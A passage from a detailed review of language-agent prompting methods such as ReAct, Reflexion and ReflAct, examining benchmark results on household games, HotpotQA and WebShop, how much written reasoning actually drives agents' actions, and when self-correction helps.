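| Put an object somewhere | 24 | 88% (21) | 92% (22) | 1 |
| Examine it under a lamp | 18 | 72% (13) | 78% (14) | 1 |
| Clean it first | 31 | 42% (13) | 58% (18) | 5 |
| Heat it first | 23 | 74% (17) | 96% (22) | 5 |
| Cool it first | 21 | 67% (14) | 86% (18) | 4 |
| Place two objects | 17 | 41% (7) | 41% (7) | 0 |
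| Sum of the types | 134 | 63% (85) | 75% (101) | 16 |
| Overall score in the paper | 134 | 45% (60) | 71% (95) | 35 |

The likely explanation is that each task type's score comes from whichever of the six prompts worked best for that type, while the overall score comes from the single best set of prompts. ReAct's average scores support this, because they involve no selection and weighting them by the number of games gives the reported 57%.

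If each agent may use its best prompt for every task type, the gap shrinks from 26 to 12 points. This comparison is reasonable because each type has its own prompt. The examples for heating an egg have no effect on a game about cleaning a knife, so an agent need not use the same numbered prompt for both. But choosing prompts by their scores on the test games raises both agents' results, and it favours the agent whose results vary more from prompt to prompt. For a user who picks the examples without testing them, the averages are a better guide, and there the gap is about 22 points.

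From these figures, thoughts seem to have made the agent less dependent on well-chosen examples. The action-only agent won 25 more games when the best prompt was chosen for each task type instead of one set for all, while ReAct won only 6 more. ReAct was still quite sensitive to its examples. Its average score was lower than the action-only agent's best score on four of the six task types, including simply putting an object somewhere (65% against 88%).

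Of the 16 additional games, 14 were of types that required the agent to clean, heat or cool something between finding it and putting it down. This fits Yao and colleagues' explanation that the action-only agent fails to split goals into subgoals or loses track of its situation. In the knife game, for example, the action-only agent found the knife in the second place it visited. The ReAct agent visited eleven places before it found the knife, but it then went to the sink.

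Thoughts made no difference when the task was to place two objects, though it involves the most subgoals and should benefit even more. The number of games is small, and the examples may be part of the reason. In one of the solved games in Yao's released code, the player puts a phone on the sofa, finds another, and writes that this is the first phone. A model that imitates this could easily lose count.

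The action-only prompts also contain errors. The printed cleaning example has a leftover thought, and the released example for the lamp task has a stray "OK." where a thought used to be. Neither is likely to explain a gap of even 12 points. A leftover thought that names the next step would, if anything, help the action-only agent.

### Why ReAct fell short on HotpotQA

On HotpotQA, both agents with access to Wikipedia did worse than the same model answering from memory. The model scored 29.4% when it reasoned without acting, and still scored 28.7% when it answered immediately without reasoning. Yao and colleagues deliberately used a weak search tool that needed an article's exact title, because they wanted the model to find information by reasoning about what to search for.

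The gain from thoughts was also small, at 1.7 points on HotpotQA and 2.0 on FEVER. Choosing different questions shifted the scores about as much. On random samples of 500 questions, the same ReAct agent scored 29.4% on HotpotQA and 62.2% on FEVER, which is 2.0 and 1.3 points above the main results. The agents with and without thoughts probably answered the same questions, which would make the comparison between them more reliable than this suggests.

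To find out what went wrong, the researchers read a random sample of 200 HotpotQA attempts. They took 50 with correct answers and 50 with incorrect ones from ReAct, and the same number of each from reasoning without acting.

| | ReAct | Reasoning without acting |
|---|---|---|
| Failures due to wrong reasoning, including loops | 47% | 16% |
| Failures due to an unhelpful search | 23% | |
| Failures due to invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
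| Failures because the stored answer was worded differently | 29% | 28% |
| Successes that relied on invented facts or reasoning | 6% | 14% |

Access to Wikipedia almost eliminated invented facts, the main problem for the model that worked from memory, but ReAct made many more reasoning errors than that model. Yao and colleagues attribute these errors to the fixed pattern of thought, action and observation, which leaves the model less free to structure its reasoning. For one question, the agent had to find the middle name of an actress who appeared in "Hairspray" with nine other people. It planned to search for all nine, starting with the first, though searching for the musical would have been more promising.

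A frequent error of the ReAct agent was repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Written reasoning therefore does not reliably prevent loops like the one that trapped the action-only agent in the kitchen, and thoughts can become part of the loop. The paper suggests that the cause may be always choosing the most probable next word. This is plausible, since doing so also makes repetition more likely in ordinary text.

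ReAct probably lost many points because of these loops. In another experiment, the agent had seven steps to answer a HotpotQA question. If it did not finish, the system discarded the attempt, had the model write 21 chains of thought from memory and took the most common answer. This raised the score from 27.4% to 35.1%. The whole gain of 7.7 points must have come from questions ReAct had left unanswered, since the fallback applied only to them. The vote alone was right on 33.4% of all questions, so if it did equally well on the unanswered ones, ReAct had failed to answer about 23% of the questions in time. Allowing more steps did not help, which also suggests that the agent was stuck and did not just need more time.

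On FEVER, the opposite order worked best. The system took the vote first and used ReAct only if no answer won at least half of the 21 votes. This scored 64.6%, compared with 60.4% for voting alone and 60.9% for ReAct alone. A split vote was apparently a useful sign that the model lacked the answer and needed to look it up. The best combinations still scored far below specialised systems trained on the two datasets, which reached 67.5% on HotpotQA and 89.5% on FEVER.

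Nearly three in ten of ReAct's failures were correct answers worded differently from the stored answers, though this happened just as often with the other method. Some stored answers were also out of date. One question was about the size of a hotel that had grown since the dataset was created. Only ReAct found the current figure, although the action-only agent had the same access to the web.

### Thoughts that only restate the current subgoal

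Inner Monologue had already put text about the robot's situation into a planner's context. To test whether ReAct's freer thoughts add anything, Yao and colleagues rewrote the thoughts in the household examples. With these examples, the agent could only break the current goal into subgoals and name the current subgoal, which it did before almost every command. It no longer noted that a subgoal was complete, worked out which one came next, or considered where an object might be.

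The restricted version solved 53% of the games with its best prompt and 48% on average, compared with 71% and 57% for ReAct. On the knife task, it began by writing that it needed to find a clean knife and put it on a countertop, so it had no subgoal for cleaning the knife. It put the dirty knife on a countertop and then wrote that it needed to put it there. It tried five more times before the printed record ends, and each time nothing happened.

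This run shows that a wrong thought can keep an agent in a loop just as a repeated command can. But cleaning is a slightly unfortunate example, because it is the only type of task where the restricted version beat ReAct, both on average (59% against 39%) and with the best prompts (68% against 58%).

The restricted version also compares less favourably with the action-only agent than the overall scores suggest. When each agent uses its best prompt for each task type, the restricted version solves about 60% of the games and the action-only agent solves 63%. Just naming the current subgoal at every step therefore seems to have helped little, if at all.

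The reason is less clear, because the two versions differ in how often they write thoughts as well as in what the thoughts contain. In the released code, each thought uses one of the agent's 49 steps, so an agent that thinks before every command can issue only about 24 commands. If the same limit applied to the experiments with PaLM, the restricted agent may have run out of steps in games that require a long search. The comparison is also not a full test of Inner Monologue, because the model wrote every thought itself, whereas Inner Monologue's success messages and lists of objects came from outside the language model.

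### Small models gained from thoughts only after training

ReAct is hard for a model to learn from a prompt, because it has to learn both how to act and how to reason about its actions from a few examples. Yao and colleagues tested two smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 and 62 billion parameters, on HotpotQA. When these models only had examples in their prompts, ReAct did worse than the other three methods: acting without thoughts, reasoning without acting, and answering immediately.

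Training reversed this, making ReAct the best of the four methods at both sizes. The researchers collected 3,000 attempts in which the largest model had reached the correct answer, and trained the smaller models to reproduce the thoughts and actions in them. They also trained models for the other methods. With ReAct, the trained 8-billion-parameter model did better than any prompted 62-billion-parameter model, and the trained 62-billion-parameter model did better than any prompted 540-billion-parameter model.

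Much of this improvement came from learning to look things up. The two methods that used Wikipedia did significantly better after training than the two that relied on memory. According to the paper, a model trained to answer from memory mostly memorises facts, some of them false, whereas a model trained to search learns a skill it can apply to new questions. The models that answered from memory also started to get worse early in training, while the ones that searched generally kept improving. The models that searched were trained for 4,000 steps of 64 examples each, or about 85 passes through the 3,000 attempts.

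The evidence that thoughts help is ReAct's lead over the trained action-only model. The experiment covers only one dataset, but it suggests that the benefit depends on the model having learned to write useful thoughts.

### Reading and editing an agent's thoughts

Yao and colleagues also claim that because the agent writes its reasoning in plain language, a person can read why it acts as it does, see which facts came from the environment and which from the model, and correct the reasoning when it goes wrong.

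In one demonstration, an agent playing a household game had to find keychains. It failed after step 17, a thought that contained a false statement. A person deleted that statement and later added a few hints to the thought at step 23. The agent continued from the edited text and completed the task, which saved the person from typing dozens of commands.

A person can plausibly correct a ReAct agent by editing one of its thoughts, because the model processes the edited thought like any other part of its context. Correcting an action-only agent is harder. A person can replace one of its commands, but the new command does not contain the reason for the change, so the agent may return to its old course at the next step.

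Before anyone could rely on this kind of control, researchers would have to show that people can spot the faulty thought, that the agent follows the correction, and that the method works in more than one game. The paper gives a single successful example and leaves systematic tests to future work. The person in that example also had to know enough about the task to recognise the false statement and supply useful hints.

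In the locked-file experiment, agents followed the plan in their reasoning more than the individual facts, so an edit to the reasoning may have to change the plan as well.

An agent's thoughts don't always predict its actions either. Someone who read the shopping agent's last thought would have expected it to buy the pack of 6, and might have stepped in to prevent a mistake it was not about to make. Here the action was better than the thought, but it could just as easily have been worse.

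In *Research Statement*, a later summary of his work, Yao still lists the ability to diagnose and modify agents through their thoughts as a main advantage of ReAct. He calls ReAct the most widespread method for language agents and the core of LangChain, a software package that millions of developers had downloaded. He also notes that in ReAct, as in other forms of written reasoning, the model writes from beginning to end without going back, so it is bound to make mistakes in a long task and has no built-in way to correct them.

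## Whether the content of the thoughts causes the gain

The ReAct shopping agent bought the right product even though several of its thoughts were inaccurate. Thoughts may therefore help for reasons other than what they state, or most of the gain may come from the solved examples in the prompt. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati argued for the second explanation in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024). They altered the examples and measured how many household games the agents still solved. The numbers below come from the journal version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), which adds the shopping task and a newer GPT-4.

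### Changing the thoughts in the examples

Bhambri and colleagues used Yao's released code and rewrote the solved examples in several ways:

- "Guidance first" merges all the thoughts into one at the start. The player does not yet know where anything is, so "Now I find a spraybottle" becomes "Once I find a spraybottle".
- "General guidance first" also replaces the names with phrases such as "the object" and "the desired location".
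- "Uninformative text" replaces every thought with advice to take a deep breath and work step by step.
- "Reversed thoughts" puts the sentences of each thought in the opposite order.
- "Failed commands" adds two commands that fail, each followed by "Nothing happens."
- "Explained failures" also adds a thought that gives the reason for each failure.

Two GPT-3.5 models played all 134 test games. GPT-4 and Claude Opus, a 2024 model, played 60 games each, ten of every type. The table shows the percentage solved.

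| Solved examples | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4, older | GPT-4, newer | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 23.3 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| No thoughts | 34.3 | 44 | | 70 | 43.3 |
| Guidance first | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 40 | 50 |
| General guidance first | 41 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 26.6 | 46.6 |
| Uninformative text | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Reversed thoughts | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
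| Failed commands | 43.3 | 47 | 50 | 60 | 53.3 |
| Explained failures | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 30 |

Moving the guidance to the start helped every model except Claude Opus. This is good evidence that thoughts don't have to alternate with actions, but a plan at the start is still written reasoning. The change may also have helped because thoughts count toward the step limit, so an agent that thinks only once has more steps left for commands.

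In one printed run, a ReAct agent had to put a pencil on a shelf. It found the pencil, then rejected shelf 1 because it was empty and shelf 2 because there was a mug on it. It wrote many more thoughts and failed. When given guidance first, the agent solved the task. The content of the thoughts seems to have affected the failed run, but for the worse.

With uninformative text in place of real thoughts, GPT-3.5-Turbo did about as well, and both versions of GPT-4 did somewhat better. But Claude Opus fell from 56.6% to 30%, and GPT-3.5-Instruct lost almost ten points. The 2024 preprint had reported a lower ReAct score for GPT-3.5-Instruct, 44.7%, which made its loss look smaller.

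The preprint also reported no results without thoughts, so it could show which features of ReAct mattered but not whether ReAct was better than acting directly. The journal version makes this comparison for four models. ReAct did better with GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude Opus, and worse with GPT-3.5-Turbo and the newer GPT-4. Only GPT-4's difference, 16 games with ReAct against 42 without it, is clearly too large to be chance. The other differences are eight or nine games. The paper's confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude are too narrow, since they have the width that 100 games would give.

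The two models that did better with ReAct than without thoughts also declined most when uninformative text replaced their thoughts, as expected if thoughts help through their content. The other two did no better with real thoughts, so replacing those thoughts did not hurt their performance. With four models and such small differences, this is only weak evidence.

GPT-4's low ReAct score is odd, because the older GPT-3 had solved 78.4% of the games in Yao's experiments. Formatting may be part of the reason. GPT-4o solved no games in any version because it wrapped its commands in explanations that the game could not parse. The Claude models needed an extra instruction to give one action at a time, and the same instruction cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate to 1%. The scores therefore partly measure how well a chat model follows an unfamiliar format.

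The agents in the "failed commands" version were action-only, although the paper treats this version as a weaker form of guidance. The printed prompt contains no thoughts, and Bhambri and colleagues note that the models wrote thoughts only if the examples had them. The examples showed a player recovering from mistakes, and three of the four models did better with them than with action-only examples that contained no mistakes.

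The WebShop results add little evidence. No model bought the right product more than 9% of the time in any version, whereas ReAct had originally reached 40%. GPT-4 and Claude Opus received only 50 instructions each in the main test, so GPT-4's scores of 4% with ReAct and 8% without thoughts represent only two and four correct purchases. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that scores were low because their randomly chosen instructions had less in common with the solved example. However, GPT-3 had reached 35.8% in Yao's released results, so some other difference in the setup seems a more likely cause.

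### Examples that do not match the task

Bhambri and colleagues also varied the examples given to agents that wrote thoughts. They replaced one or both of ReAct's two matching examples with games of another type, or gave the agent six examples, one of each type. In other versions, they replaced the names of objects with synonyms or used the shortest possible solutions.

| Solved examples | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4, newer | Claude Opus |
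|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the same type (ReAct) | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| One of the same type, one other | 28.3 | 17.9 | 20 | 60 |
| Two of another type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| One of each type | 32 | Too long | 23.3 | 50 |
| Synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 10 | 50 |
| Shortest solutions | 20.1 | 39.5 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

Every model failed almost completely without a matching example. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the agents mostly imitate the prompt instead of reasoning from it.

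Part of the collapse has a simpler cause. The prompt doesn't list the commands, so the agent has to learn them from the examples. An agent that had to heat something saw two example games about putting an object somewhere, and neither contained the command for heating. The same problem arose in games about cleaning, cooling and using a lamp.

Two smaller tests avoid this problem and show that the agent does depend on matching examples. GPT-3.5-Instruct solved 52% of the two-object games with matching examples but only 9% with examples that place a single object, even though it only had to repeat what they showed. With examples about heating, its success rate at putting an object somewhere fell from 18% to 0%. Those examples include picking up an object and putting it down, so the agent had seen every step it needed.

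A mistake in the prompt makes the synonym test less informative. An automatic replacement turned "pen" into "ballpointpen" even inside other words, so the example player types "oballpointpen refrigerator 1" instead of "open refrigerator 1". An agent that copied this command would fail for reasons unrelated to synonyms.

These tests show that ReAct still depended on its examples even with thoughts. None of them gave mismatched examples to an action-only agent, so they don't show whether such an agent would have done even worse. Putting the guidance first helped a little. GPT-3.5-Turbo then solved 10.4% of the games with two mismatched examples, compared with 1.6% for ReAct.

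### Experiments that replace the reasoning

A more direct test is to change what an agent has just written and see what it does next. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, did this in the same household game. For each of several possible commands, a language model writes a note predicting what the game will return, then rates the command from 1 to 9 with the note in view. The agent carries out the highest-rated command. Chen and Chen varied only the notes.

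They tested three models on 1,590 single decisions for which they knew the best command, and Qwen3.8-27B on 134 full games.

| Note on each command | Change in correct decisions, in points | Full games solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 81.3% |
| Neutral text of the same length | −1.1 to −0.1 | |
| Purpose of the command | +1.0 to +1.9 | 86.6% |
| Last observation at that place | −3.4 to −0.1 | 87.3% |
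| The model's own prediction | −1.2 to +0.1 | 90.3% |
| Predictions swapped between commands | −8.2 to −5.2 | 76.1% |
| True result of the command | +8.1 to +11.0 | 88.8% |

Neutral text made almost no difference, but predictions attached to the wrong commands did clear harm, so the model was using the content of the notes. In one decision, Llama-3.1-8B was at a garbage can and had to pick up a CD there. At first it rated taking the CD highest. In its note on going to the garbage can, where it already was, it predicted that it would arrive and find the CD, and it then rated this useless move highest. When the note gave the true result, "Nothing happens.", the move's rating fell well below that of taking the CD.

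In full games, the model's own predictions, though usually wrong, helped as much as the true results. When the agent followed a prediction that its target was in a new place, it found the target there only 32% of the time. Chen and Chen think the notes help because, when the model has to choose, they restate what it already knows or believes, so it doesn't have to search a long history. The agent also returned less often to places it had already checked.

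This experiment ran each condition only once, and notes on a fixed set of commands are more limited than ReAct's free thoughts. The full games also had no version with neutral text, which would have been the closest match to the test by Bhambri and colleagues.

Thoughts also concentrate an agent's probability on fewer commands. In the household game, *ReflAct* (2025) measured the entropy of Llama-3.1-8B's choices, which is high when many commands have similar probabilities. The entropy averaged 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with ReAct, though lower entropy doesn't necessarily mean more accurate choices.

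Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found that the moves of gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model from OpenAI, similarly depended on the content of its reasoning. The model had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. The researchers inserted the beginning of its reasoning from one decision into another decision and had it choose a move immediately. On average, the model gave a probability of 60 to 67% to the move it had made where the inserted reasoning came from, and 13 to 17% to the move it had originally made in the second decision. Mouseli and Moayedi saw the same effect when they swapped their agents' reasoning about locked files.

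Even one sentence could have a large effect on the model's choice of move. When Okcu and colleagues added a statement that the model's second choice was correct, it switched to that move in every case where its original move had a probability below 70%. When the original move's probability was above 95%, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed its preference less than 10% of the time. But the model's preferred move typically settled about halfway through its own reasoning, and the rest of the text had no visible effect on the choice.

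Training can make a model less likely to follow bad reasoning. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, rewarded a model for picking an expert's command over an alternative, regardless of the reasons it wrote. They then inserted a plausible but wrong argument for the alternative in 400 new household decisions. The original model chose the alternative 81.75% of the time, and the trained one 28.25%. In this choice between two commands, the trained model was right 86.5% of the time with its own reasoning and 80.75% when it had to choose without any, a difference of only about six points.

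Inserted text may not have the same effect as reasoning the model writes itself. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that hand-made edits had small and unstable effects on decisions compared with resampling, in which the model rewrites its own reasoning many times. The experiments with agents are therefore better evidence that the content of a thought can change an action than they are of how often this happens in normal use.

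### Correct reasoning followed by the wrong action

An agent can reason correctly but fail to act on that reasoning, which is known as the knowing-doing gap. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap with a simple game. The agent has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can from a row of buttons, each with a different average reward that it doesn't know. It has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying the others.

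A standard method, called upper confidence bound or UCB, chooses the button $a$ with the highest value of

$$\bar{r}_a + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_a}}.$$

Here $\bar{r}_a$ is the average reward from the button so far, $N_a$ the number of times the agent has pressed it, $t$ the total number of presses and $c$ a constant. The second term favours buttons that the agent has rarely pressed, and the agent presses untried buttons first.

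Schmied and colleagues told Google's Gemma2 27B model to write out this method, calculate the values and act on them. They called a choice optimal if it had the highest UCB value of all the buttons, and greedy if it had the highest value only among the buttons already tried. The table shows shares of all decisions.

| | Greedy choice | Optimal choice | Other choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation | 58.1% | 21.6% | 10.6% |
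| Wrong calculation | 7.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The model correctly worked out which button to press in about 90% of decisions (the paper's text gives 87%). After a correct calculation, it pressed that button only 24% of the time and made the greedy choice 64% of the time. By these definitions, the correct and greedy choices can differ only while some button is still untried. The gap therefore comes mostly from the model working out that it should try a new button and then pressing one it has already tried.

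The reasoning is still useful. The model chose the optimal button about four times as often after a correct calculation as after a wrong one. In ordinary play with ten buttons, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma2 models tried about 65% of the buttons with chain of thought and 25% without it.

Small models also tended to repeat the most frequent action in their history, which Schmied and colleagues call frequency bias. They gave the models histories in which one button appeared up to 100 times in a row. The 2-billion-parameter model then chose the most frequent button in 96% of cases, whatever its reward, while the 27-billion-parameter model did so in 14%. Wen and colleagues found that robot policies copy past actions in a similar way.

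Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning reduced both problems. Schmied and colleagues rewarded the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models for the results of their button presses and penalised replies without a valid action. The smaller model then tried 12% more of the buttons. When the history contained at most ten repetitions, it chose the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70%, but the rate remained high after many repetitions. A bonus for pressing untried buttons increased exploration further. Schmied and colleagues conclude that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, though in their main results they measure the gap only in the untrained 27-billion-parameter model.

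Without written reasoning, the 2-billion-parameter model barely matched, after this training, the untrained model that reasoned. But when it was trained to imitate 32,000 games played by UCB, it came close to UCB's performance whether or not the examples included reasoning. An action-only agent can therefore learn this task if it has enough expert data.

The balance between knowing and doing varies between models. *PaperGuide* (2026) used a three-button version of the test on Qwen2.5-7B. The model's reasoning was right in 13.7% of steps, and it acted on that reasoning in 41.6% of those steps, so its main weakness was the calculation. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) looked at tasks that require an external tool. In the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B, cases where the model knew it needed the tool but failed to use it correctly were 42.58 percentage points more common than the reverse. In the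 version trained to think first, the difference was 1.96 points.

How often an agent seems to contradict itself also depends on how researchers identify its conclusion. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), language models played poker. Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to contradict itself in 26.4% of decisions when a program inferred each decision from the wording of the reasoning, but in 0.7% when the model had to state its decision on a separate line. The program had often picked out an action that the model had only considered.

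Most of the real inconsistency came earlier, between the reasoning and the stated decision. In one hand, Haiku estimated a 42% chance of winning and wrote down a rule to raise if the chance was above about 22%. It then decided only to call (match the current bet) because its hand had "marginal strength". A third of Haiku's classifiable errors were of this kind, and almost all were too cautious. Instructing Haiku to apply the rule mechanically reduced these errors from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. Schmied and colleagues compared the calculated values directly with the final choice, so the gap they found could have arisen at either point.

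Agents can also act against a fact they report correctly. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it answered that the way was blocked.

It is also hard to tell how much such failures hurt performance. An agent may do badly because it misjudged the situation or because it acted wrongly despite judging it correctly. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) separates the two in a simulated business by comparing the agent with a statistical policy that receives the same observations. Without this comparison, a researcher might blame an agent for not acting on something it could not have known.

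### A test that would separate the explanations

Bhambri and colleagues have shown that agents can solve household games without ReAct's format, and that prompted agents rely heavily on matching examples. The replacement experiments show that agents often act on the content of their reasoning, even when it is wrong. We don't know how much of ReAct's original gain came from that content, because nobody has published a test of PaLM with uninformative thoughts, and Google has since retired the model.

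A clearer test would have one model play the same games with no thoughts, with its own thoughts, with neutral text of the same length, and with thoughts it had written for a different game. The agent would get a full list of commands, the program would accept any clearly stated one, and thoughts would not use up steps. The agent would play every version twice, once with matching examples and once with examples of another type. If the examples explain the gain, all versions should score about the same with matching examples and drop by a similar amount with mismatched ones. If the content matters, the agent's own thoughts should lead to higher scores than the neutral text, even with mismatched examples, where the agent has to work out more for itself.

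## Reasoning about results after an action

A ReAct agent can use a thought to examine what its last command did, but the method doesn't require this, and many ReAct thoughts only name the next step. Later designs require the agent to examine its results, either after a whole attempt has failed or before each new action.

### Writing a lesson after a failed attempt

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, let an agent try the same task several times and write down a lesson after each failure. The procedure is a loop:

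1. The agent attempts the task. In the household game, it was a ReAct agent running on GPT-3.
2. An evaluator judges the attempt. This can be a fixed rule, a set of tests or another call to a language model.
3. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the record and writes what went wrong and what to do differently.
4. The program resets the task and places the lesson in the agent's context for the next attempt.

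The model's parameters never change. A lesson is a thought that survives the reset, and the household agent kept only its last three.

The household game signals when a task is complete but never that an attempt has failed. Shinn and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as failed if the agent repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or if it took more than 30 actions. The knife run would have counted as failed no later than command 31, when it passed the 30-action limit.

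In one game, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1 and took the mug. It then wrote that it still had to find a lamp, tried to go to desk 1, where it already was, and moved on to desk 2. There it tried twice to use the lamp, and nothing happened. The agent wrote in its lesson that it should have looked for the lamp first, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On its second attempt, it went straight to desk 1, took the mug and switched on the lamp.

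The lesson was wrong about why the agent failed. The order made no difference, since the agent took the mug first again when it succeeded. The agent instead benefited from knowing where the lamp was, which helped only because the reset put every object back in the same place. Shinn and colleagues list two ways the lessons help an agent, which are searching a room over several attempts and finding an early mistake in a long attempt.

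Within 12 rounds, the agent solved 130 of the 134 games, counting a game as solved if any attempt succeeded. The right comparison is with a ReAct agent that also restarted after each failure but wrote no lessons, which stopped improving after six or seven rounds and ended about 22 percentage points lower. The 71% that ReAct reached isn't comparable because it came from single attempts.

The lessons did not help on every task. On 100 WebShop instructions, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the agent was not improving and its lessons were not useful. They think WebShop required more varied searches than the agent came up with.

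### Why the agent needs a reliable sign of failure

The programming experiments in *Reflexion* show how much an agent's results depend on the evaluator. The agent, running on GPT-4, wrote its own tests for each program and revised the program if it failed them. This raised the share of correct programs from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, but the share fell from 80% to 77% on MBPP, another set.

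Shinn and colleagues blame tests that were too easy to pass. Of the MBPP programs that passed the agent's tests, 16% were wrong, compared with 1% on HumanEval. But accepting a program that is already wrong doesn't lower the score. If the drop below 80% is more than chance, the agent must also have broken some correct programs. It had many opportunities, because 59% of the MBPP programs that failed its tests were correct.

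A test on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust separated the two parts of the method.

| Agent | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt | 30 |
| Writes lessons but runs no tests | 26 |
| Runs tests but writes no lessons | 30 |
| Runs tests and writes lessons | 34 |

Without tests, the agent could not tell whether its program already worked, so it kept editing and sometimes made it worse. Each difference is only four problems, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

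Larger experiments support the same conclusion. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested models that answered a question, reviewed the answer and then answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped as soon as they matched. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

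| Model and questions | First answer | Revised, with the program stopping at a correct answer | Revised twice without this help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

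When the program stops at a correct answer, the score cannot fall, because the model never revises a correct answer. On multiple-choice questions such as the common-sense set, even random new guesses would raise the score. Huang and colleagues point out that Reflexion had this advantage on HotpotQA, where the program used the stored answers to decide which questions the agent should retry. With GPT-4, that agent's score had risen from 39% to 51%.

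Without the help, every score in the table fell. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the mathematics problems, and when it changed one, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. They add that asking a model to review its answer may itself lead the model to change it.

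These 2023 models were trained without the reinforcement learning that produced later reasoning models. The questions also differ from agent tasks, where the model gets new information after each action instead of only rereading its own answer. Even an observation like "Nothing happens." is evidence from outside the model.

Reflexion is still in use, sometimes with more frequent checks. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026), an evaluator scores the agent's record after each action. If the score is zero, the model writes a new plan, and the agent keeps up to three of these plans. An agent that reflects during an attempt doesn't have to wait for a reset, which many real tasks don't allow.

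### Stating the situation before each action

*ReflAct* (2025) needs neither a reset nor a failure signal. It replaces ReAct's instruction to think about the current condition and plan future actions with one to reflect on the agent's state in relation to the task goal. After finding a spray bottle, a ReAct agent might write that it must now take the bottle. A ReflAct agent writes that it is at cabinet 2 and has found the bottle, which brings it closer to its goal of putting the bottle on the toilet.

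In one ReflAct run, the agent starts by making the same mistake as in the knife run. It has to cool a lettuce, picks one up from a countertop and tries to cool it with the fridge without going there first. Nothing happens. The agent then writes that it is at the countertop, holding the lettuce, and that cooling failed because it has to be at the fridge. It goes to the fridge and cools the lettuce.

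In another game, a ReAct agent looking for a soap bar handled the same message less well. It tried to go to cabinet 1, where it already was, and got "Nothing happens." It then wrote that the action had been invalid and that it should try to go to cabinet 1 again. When the researchers went back to the step before the first failed command and gave the model ReflAct's instruction, it wrote that it was at cabinet 1 with empty hands and no soap bar, and went to cabinet 2 instead.

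They compared four kinds of agent: one that wrote no thoughts, a ReAct agent, one that wrote a plan before its first action and nothing afterwards, and a ReflAct agent. They tested them on ALFWorld, 211 school-level science experiments from ScienceWorld, and 20 text adventure games from Jericho. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Model and environment | No thoughts | ReAct | One plan at the start | ReflAct |
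|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ALFWorld | 76.1 | 85.1 | 85.8 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o, ScienceWorld | 50.2 | 55.9 | 55.0 | 57.8 |
| GPT-4o, Jericho | 10 | 20 | 20 | 35 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ALFWorld | 43.3 | 53.0 | 59.0 | 66.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ScienceWorld | 21.8 | 37.0 | 35.5 | 37.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Jericho | 5 | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 21.6 | 29.1 | 30.6 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ScienceWorld | 14.2 | 27.5 | 14.7 | 33.2 |
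| Llama-3.1-8B, Jericho | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ALFWorld | 53.7 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 83.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ScienceWorld | 46.4 | 53.1 | 52.6 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Jericho | 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen3-8B, ALFWorld | 60.5 | 65.7 | | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, ScienceWorld | 26.5 | 34.1 | | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, Jericho | 10 | 5 | | 20 |

ReAct usually beat acting without thoughts, but not always. With Llama-3.1-8B, neither agent finished any Jericho games, and with Qwen3-8B, ReAct finished one game and the agent without thoughts finished two. ScienceWorld also gives partial credit, and by that measure ReAct's lead shrinks to about one point for the larger models (68.7 against 67.4 for GPT-4o, and 66.4 against 65.6 for Llama-3.1-70B). In ALFWorld, ReAct failed some games that the agent without thoughts had solved.

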